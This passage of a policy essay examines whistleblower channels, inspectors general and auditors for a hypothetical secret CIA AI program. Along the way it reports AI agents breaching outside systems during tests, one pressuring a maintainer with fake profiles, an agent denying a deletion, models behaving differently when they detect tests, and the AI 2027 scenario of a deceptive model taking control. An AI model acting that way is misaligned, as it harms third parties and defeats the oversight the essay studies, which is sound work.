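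### Would new rights spread secrets or flood the channel?

Secrecy matters more for Amber Finch than for most commercial models. A description of how the agent entered a network could let a foreign government close the gap or copy the technique. Every extra recipient increases that risk, and a member of Congress may not know which details would be harmful to reveal. Gitau and colleagues partly accept this objection. They would protect some disclosures to the public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent, but not disclosures of classified information.

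*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would go much further by protecting people who give evidence of dangerous AI work to a coalition of governments. It would cover public officials and contractors and offer whistleblowers asylum. An American who gave Amber Finch's secrets to such a coalition today would risk prosecution. The United States would have to join the agreement and change its laws to remove that risk. The secrecy objection is strong against this proposal but much weaker against letting one more cleared inspector read a test record.

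The other objection is that many people who build AI worry about it, so a loose standard could overwhelm inspectors general with complaints. This is plausible, because if the 13 people who signed the 2024 letter had worked on classified programs and each had filed an urgent-concern complaint, they would have more than doubled the roughly ten the ICIG usually receives each year. Most of those complaints might have described the same general danger.

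However, the ICIG's office already sorts hundreds of hotline complaints a year. Inspectors could group similar complaints and prioritize those that identify a test, an event or a false statement. An agency could also direct objections to a whole project to a formal dissent channel, where staff can challenge a decision without alleging wrongdoing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites a recommendation that Congress extend whistleblower protection to people who use such channels, and notes that contractors would need a separate change in the law. A dissent channel would suit the Amber Finch engineer better than asking an inspector general to rule on the future of AI.

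*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examines a different solution, a central office that would receive and investigate tips and offer informants protection or payment. The study focuses on rules for AI companies and limits on chip exports, where an investigator can compare the evidence with a legal requirement. A classified program may have no such requirement that an AI agent could violate.

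A central office could still help the engineer who has no clearance and does not know whom her work is for. It could take her account of the disabled logging, identify the customer agency and pass the report to the right inspector general. For secret programs, it would need cleared staff and the authority to ask the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies who holds the contract. If they could refuse to answer, the office would know little more about Amber Finch than she does.

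## Would the report reach people able to act, and in time?

A lawful report helps only if it reaches someone who understands it and can act on it in time, which depends on several people. Amber Finch is a hypothetical CIA program whose AI agent breaks into foreign networks. Suppose one tester is in a position to see a dangerous fault. The table gives an invented probability that each step succeeds, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded.

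| Step | Invented chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The tester notices the fault | 0.8 | 80% |
| She sees that it is reportable | 0.7 | 56% |
| She is willing to report it | 0.5 | 28% |
| The inspector general believes her | 0.7 | 20% |
| The agency head forwards the report | 0.6 | 12% |
| A recipient understands it and can act | 0.5 | 6% |

These values only illustrate how quickly moderate doubts add up. Even if every step had a 90 percent chance of success, the report would succeed only 53 percent of the time. Nobody could estimate the real values, because faults that no one noticed or reported can't be counted.

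It also shows that fixing the weakest steps helps most. The result would rise from 6 to 7 percent if the tester were certain to notice the fault, but it would double to 12 percent if she were certain to report it. Real cases have stalled at different steps. The A-12's analysts foresaw the overruns, but senior officials did not press the program manager about them. In 2019, the inspector general believed the complaint, but the acting DNI held it back.

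### More witnesses, and why they may all stay silent

Most programs have more than one witness. If each witness independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one of five reports is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). With 50 witnesses, it is over 99 percent.

Extra witnesses help much less with the later steps, because their reports go to the same inspector general, agency head and committees. With the values above, the last three steps together have a 21 percent chance of success, so adding witnesses cannot raise the overall chance above that unless a second report makes the first more believable.

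Witnesses are also unlikely to decide independently. They have the same supervisor and similar secrecy agreements, and they remember what happened to the last person who complained. Suppose each witness has a 1 percent chance of reporting in the half of programs where people are frightened, and a 19 percent chance in the other half. The average is still 10 percent. But with 50 witnesses per program, the chance of at least one report is only about 40 percent in programs where people are frightened and close to 100 percent in the others, or 70 percent overall. Nearly all the missing reports come from the programs where people are frightened, which may well be the ones with the most to hide.

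Colleagues can also encourage one another, as the NSA veterans who complained together about Trailblazer may have done. This is less likely in a program whose staff cannot discuss their work outside a small compartment.

### What changes when the program builds AI

AI may reduce the number of witnesses. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models were writing most of its new code, and other laboratories described a similar shift. If a secret program needs five engineers instead of 50, the chance of a report in the simple example falls from over 99 percent to 41 percent.

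The people who remain may see less of what goes wrong. Anyone on deck can watch a submarine ignore an abort command, but an AI agent's misconduct may appear only in a log that nobody reads. Anthropic's models hacked into three outside companies during tests in 2026. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and whose job it was to review them.

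Sometimes the log an auditor needs does not exist. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off both the safety filters and the recording of suspicious conversations on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where people from outside vendors converse with the models and rate them. About 50,000 people had this access between May 2025 and April 2026, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. An auditor who asked for the flagged conversations would have found none, and could have discovered the gap only by checking the raw transcripts.

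Laboratories and outside evaluators have also reported that some advanced models can detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently. Good behavior in a test is therefore weak evidence of how such a model will behave in use. A model can also mistake real use for a test. Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* reports Anthropic's explanation that it had told Claude it was inside a closed simulation, so the model treated real organizations' systems as part of an exercise. A tester on Amber Finch who reports bad behavior should therefore expect the reply that the agent had recognized it was only a test.

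One step has become slightly easier since October 2026, when the NSA and two civilian agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents in the training and testing of AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains the guidance's central term, a "control incident", as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the developer is harmed. The guidance also covers near misses and calls for tamper-resistant logs.

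The operator who saw Amber Finch's agent enter a network without authorization could use this definition to answer a supervisor who called the event a minor malfunction. The definition would not make the event an urgent concern under the ICWPA, because Congress has not changed that law's definition to match. But an inspector general with 14 days to judge the complaint would at least have the government's own description of the problem.

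### How AI incidents came to light in 2026

Outside classified work, serious AI incidents became known in several ways in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it.

Google confirmed that its Gemini models had breached outside systems during tests, but only after a press report. In another case, an outside evaluator, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, disclosed on August 4 that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organizations during a cybersecurity test. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, one agent reportedly tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it.

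| Incident | Who brought it to light | Would the route work for a secret program? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | The victim | Partly: a victim could report the damage without knowing who caused it |
| Three breaches by Anthropic's models | The developer, after a rival's disclosure | Rarely: programs seldom hear of one another's failures |
| Gemini test breaches | The press, then the developer | Not lawfully, if the evidence is classified |
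| Mythos 5's attacks on real people | A foreign government's evaluator | Only if the agency gave the evaluator access, and then without publication |

Victims are the hardest source to silence, because they need no clearance to notice an intrusion. But Amber Finch's intended targets are foreign networks, and their owners would complain to their own governments, if they noticed at all. An American hospital whose network the agent entered by mistake could call the FBI, but investigators without access to the program might spend months looking for a foreign hacker.

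Anthropic found the breaches because it went looking after another company admitted to one. If two secret programs in separate compartments had made the same configuration error, the manager of one would probably never learn that the other had found and fixed it.

Secrecy leaves only the developer's own review fully open, and that review can be slow. Hoefer recounts that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and that the company detected it in late September and reported it in early October. Another Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August, which the company disclosed in October. In both cases Anthropic eventually told the affected organization, which a CIA program could hardly do if its agent had done the same abroad.

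### Would the auditors recognize the fault?

GAO published an accountability framework for AI in June 2021. It covers governance, data, performance and monitoring, and gives auditors questions to ask an agency, such as whether it tracks how a system performs after putting it into use. Auditors could use these questions to catch a program that had no test plan or had stopped keeping logs. The questions are less suited to catching a model that passes its tests because it recognizes them. An auditor has to design new tests and run them on the model to catch that, and the CIA could refuse to allow this under the DNI's directive on core intelligence activities.

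Inspectors general have audited AI mostly as they audit other technology. In 2020, the Department of Defense inspector general examined how the department governed its AI work and whether its offices and contractors protected AI data with proper security controls. Such audits can find weaknesses that would let a thief copy a model, but checking passwords and access lists takes different skills from working out why an AI agent deleted a file and then denied doing so.

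Congress has little technical expertise of its own. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on technical questions, and GAO's science and technology team now does part of that work. Only eight lawmakers and a few aides can lawfully hear a report about a waived military program, and probably none of them could interpret the results of a model evaluation.

The executive branch has more specialists, but not many. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, puts the yearly budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing center at $15 million, against nearly $90 million for the British institute. In May 2026, two of the department's staff were still "sketching the problem space" for responding to AI incidents (Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). An inspector general could borrow these specialists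 if the program agreed to give them access.

A good whistleblower can make up for some of this weakness. The tester who found the fault can explain which test to repeat and what the log should contain, and the inspector general has the authority to demand both. An auditor without an insider's help may not know what to ask for.

### Jay Clayton's two jobs

Clayton became DNI on August 3, 2026. On October 4, Trump made him head of the Super Intelligence Force, a new group that coordinates federal policy on AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence". Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael, the Defense Department's undersecretary for research. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) prints Trump's full announcement, which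 assigns the group to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, and the announcement names no inspector general or congressional committee to oversee it.

The group adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its work is therefore due around February 12, 2027. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches and other incidents. The group discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, and Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, found that it was concentrating on existing law.

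If the Amber Finch tester took her complaint to the ICIG, Clayton would have to forward it, would control any security guidance and could stop the ICIG's inquiry. Yet the president has asked him to keep the country ahead in the technology she is complaining about. Clayton shares that aim. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes him saying that "the risk of not being first is high", and KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that he told CNBC in September that a pause in development would be a poor strategy.

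This conflict is milder than Gabbard's, since she controlled how an employee could tell Congress about her own conduct. Clayton has also been firm with AI companies. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that his group was considering mandatory incident reports, and that after the visa applications he and his colleagues told Anthropic to help the organizations its models had affected. MeriTalk also noted that at his confirmation hearing in July he described the DNI's office as a place of oversight, somewhat like a board of directors. A DNI who follows AI closely might understand a complaint faster than his predecessors, and he could call the official in charge the same day.

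That advantage applies to complaints Clayton agrees with. But the ICWPA matters most for complaints the official in charge would rather not pass on, such as one that would delay an important AI program while he was telling the president the country was ahead. He could still delay such a complaint through the security guidance, as happened under Gabbard, and the law names nobody to act in his place.

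The Justice Department has also set up an AI task force, which is its main contact with Clayton's group. Under an October 13 memorandum, prosecutors and other offices should notify the task force, if it asks, before opening an AI investigation, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force's listed functions do not include passing individual cases to Clayton. But an inspector general who refers a possible crime in a secret AI program should assume that officials who deal with Clayton's group may hear of it early.

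Trump could remove most of the conflict without a new law by giving the Super Intelligence Force to someone else. Or Congress could let the ICIG send complaints about programs the DNI is promoting straight to the intelligence committees, though that would reopen the old constitutional dispute with the president.

### What the White House accord's auditors can see

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on September 29, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists the accord's four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing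 method.

These auditors will probably not see classified work. The wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* applies to companies that train and deploy the most advanced models and makes no arrangement for secret customers. An auditor could examine the model before the CIA adapted it for Amber Finch, but would need a clearance and the agency's approval to examine the adapted version. The company cannot promise either. The auditor's findings would go to a board committee whose members might not have access to the program.

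The auditors' independence is a separate problem. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom therefore suggested that state officials, rather than the companies, might assign auditors. This would work less well for a secret program if the agency running it assigned the auditors.

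### Delays against the pace of AI

Suppose the length of task an AI system can complete doubles every four months, which is close to several estimates from 2026. The table shows how much that length would grow during delays like those in past cases.

| Delay | Length | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Longest the ICWPA normally allows | 21 days | 1.1 times |
| 2019 complaint | 44 days | 1.3 times |
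| 2025 complaint, before any lawmaker saw it | 257 days | 4.3 times |
| NSA inspector general's wait for access in 2001–02 | About 10 months | 5.7 times |
| GAO's longest recent wait for sensitive defense records | 23 months | 54 times |

Over 257 days, systems would go from handling two hours of skilled work to handling more than eight. By the time the committees read the Amber Finch tester's complaint, the CIA might have replaced the model she had tested. Officials could then tell lawmakers, perhaps truthfully, that her evidence was out of date.

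Delay does the most harm when a complaint concerns a particular model's behavior and the program is about to put that model into use. Some other faults still matter after a model is replaced. A false statement to Congress remains false, and a rule that lets managers skip safety tests affects the next model as much as the present one. A secret program may also take months to approve each new model, so it may lag behind the companies, which may leave more time to act on a complaint.

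Even the ICWPA's 21 days are long compared with the deadlines now being discussed for AI companies. Newsom's panel wants to cut the time for reporting a critical safety incident to California from 15 days to 48 hours, Jefferson Public Radio reported. But the ICWPA's periods are maximums, so an inspector general who received a credible report of an AI agent loose on a hospital's network could send it to the DNI the same day, and the DNI could forward it that evening.

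### The leak in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, safety researchers at a fictional American company find evidence that its most capable model is deceiving them and working toward its own goals. Few people outside the company know how advanced the model is. In October 2027, a whistleblower leaks an internal memo on the evidence to the *New York Times*. The public is alarmed, and the government tightens its supervision of the company through a committee of company leaders and officials.

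The scenario then has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using the model because it fears losing to China, and AI systems eventually take control and kill almost everyone. In the other, the committee slows down, brings in outside researchers and replaces the model with one that humans can monitor more easily. The leak is the same in both, so informing people who can act does not ensure that they act well.

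The scenario is fiction, so it cannot show that official channels would fail, and Kokotajlo's dispute with OpenAI may have made a leak seem natural to him. But the leak is plausible because it bypasses the agency head and creates the kind of public pressure that probably helped get the 2019 complaint released. A complaint filed in September 2027 that took 257 days would have reached Congress in about June 2028, long after the committee had made its choice.

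A leak also carries risks that the story can leave out. If the memo were classified, the whistleblower could go to prison, and a foreign government might learn how the model worked. Reporters may also get technical details wrong, which makes it easy for officials to dismiss the rest.

### Auditors inside the program

Putting an auditor inside the program from the start would reduce the dependence on whistleblowers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. Secret agencies can do this too. The NSA once had a GAO team working full-time on its premises. An auditor inside Amber Finch could read the logs every week, watch tests as they happened and ask for new ones. Nobody would have to persuade the program to read in an investigator after a complaint arrived.

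The six-step model can illustrate how much this might help. Suppose the auditor has a 60 percent chance of noticing the fault, a 90 percent chance of recognizing it as reportable, a 90 percent chance of reporting it, and an 80 percent chance of being believed. If the chances for the last two steps stay the same, the chance that all six succeed is about 12 percent, twice the tester's. If the auditor could also report directly to cleared committee staff who included AI specialists, and the chances for those two steps rose to 95 and 80 percent, the overall chance would be about 30 percent. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they suggest that an embedded auditor would solve only part of the problem if the findings still had to pass through a reluctant agency head.

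Another option is an inspector general for AI alone. Congress created special inspectors general for reconstruction in Iraq and Afghanistan, where several agencies were spending the money. A similar office for AI could hire one team of specialists, so that each agency's inspector general would not have to compete for its own.

Agencies would object that each arrangement tells more people about the secret program. This objection is weak against an embedded auditor, because one or two more people in a program of 50 add little risk. It is stronger against a central office, whose files would describe the weaknesses of every secret AI program in the country. The office could limit the danger by keeping each program's records at the agency that runs it.

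A more serious worry is that embedded auditors come to see the program as its managers do, because they share an office with the people they are checking and may hope to work with them later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector stays at one plant. An AI program could rotate its auditors too, although few people have both the clearances and the skills. A special inspector general would also face political pressure. The president could dismiss one, as he dismissed other inspectors general in January 2025, and the DNI or the secretary of defense might ask for the same power to stop inquiries that they now have over existing inspectors general.

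The new Congress may be more willing to try. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Wiblin sees signs, though not clear ones, of very large majorities for protecting AI whistleblowers and requiring incident reports to Congress. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so an override would need Republican votes. Sponsors could instead add a provision for cleared auditors to the annual defense bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto.
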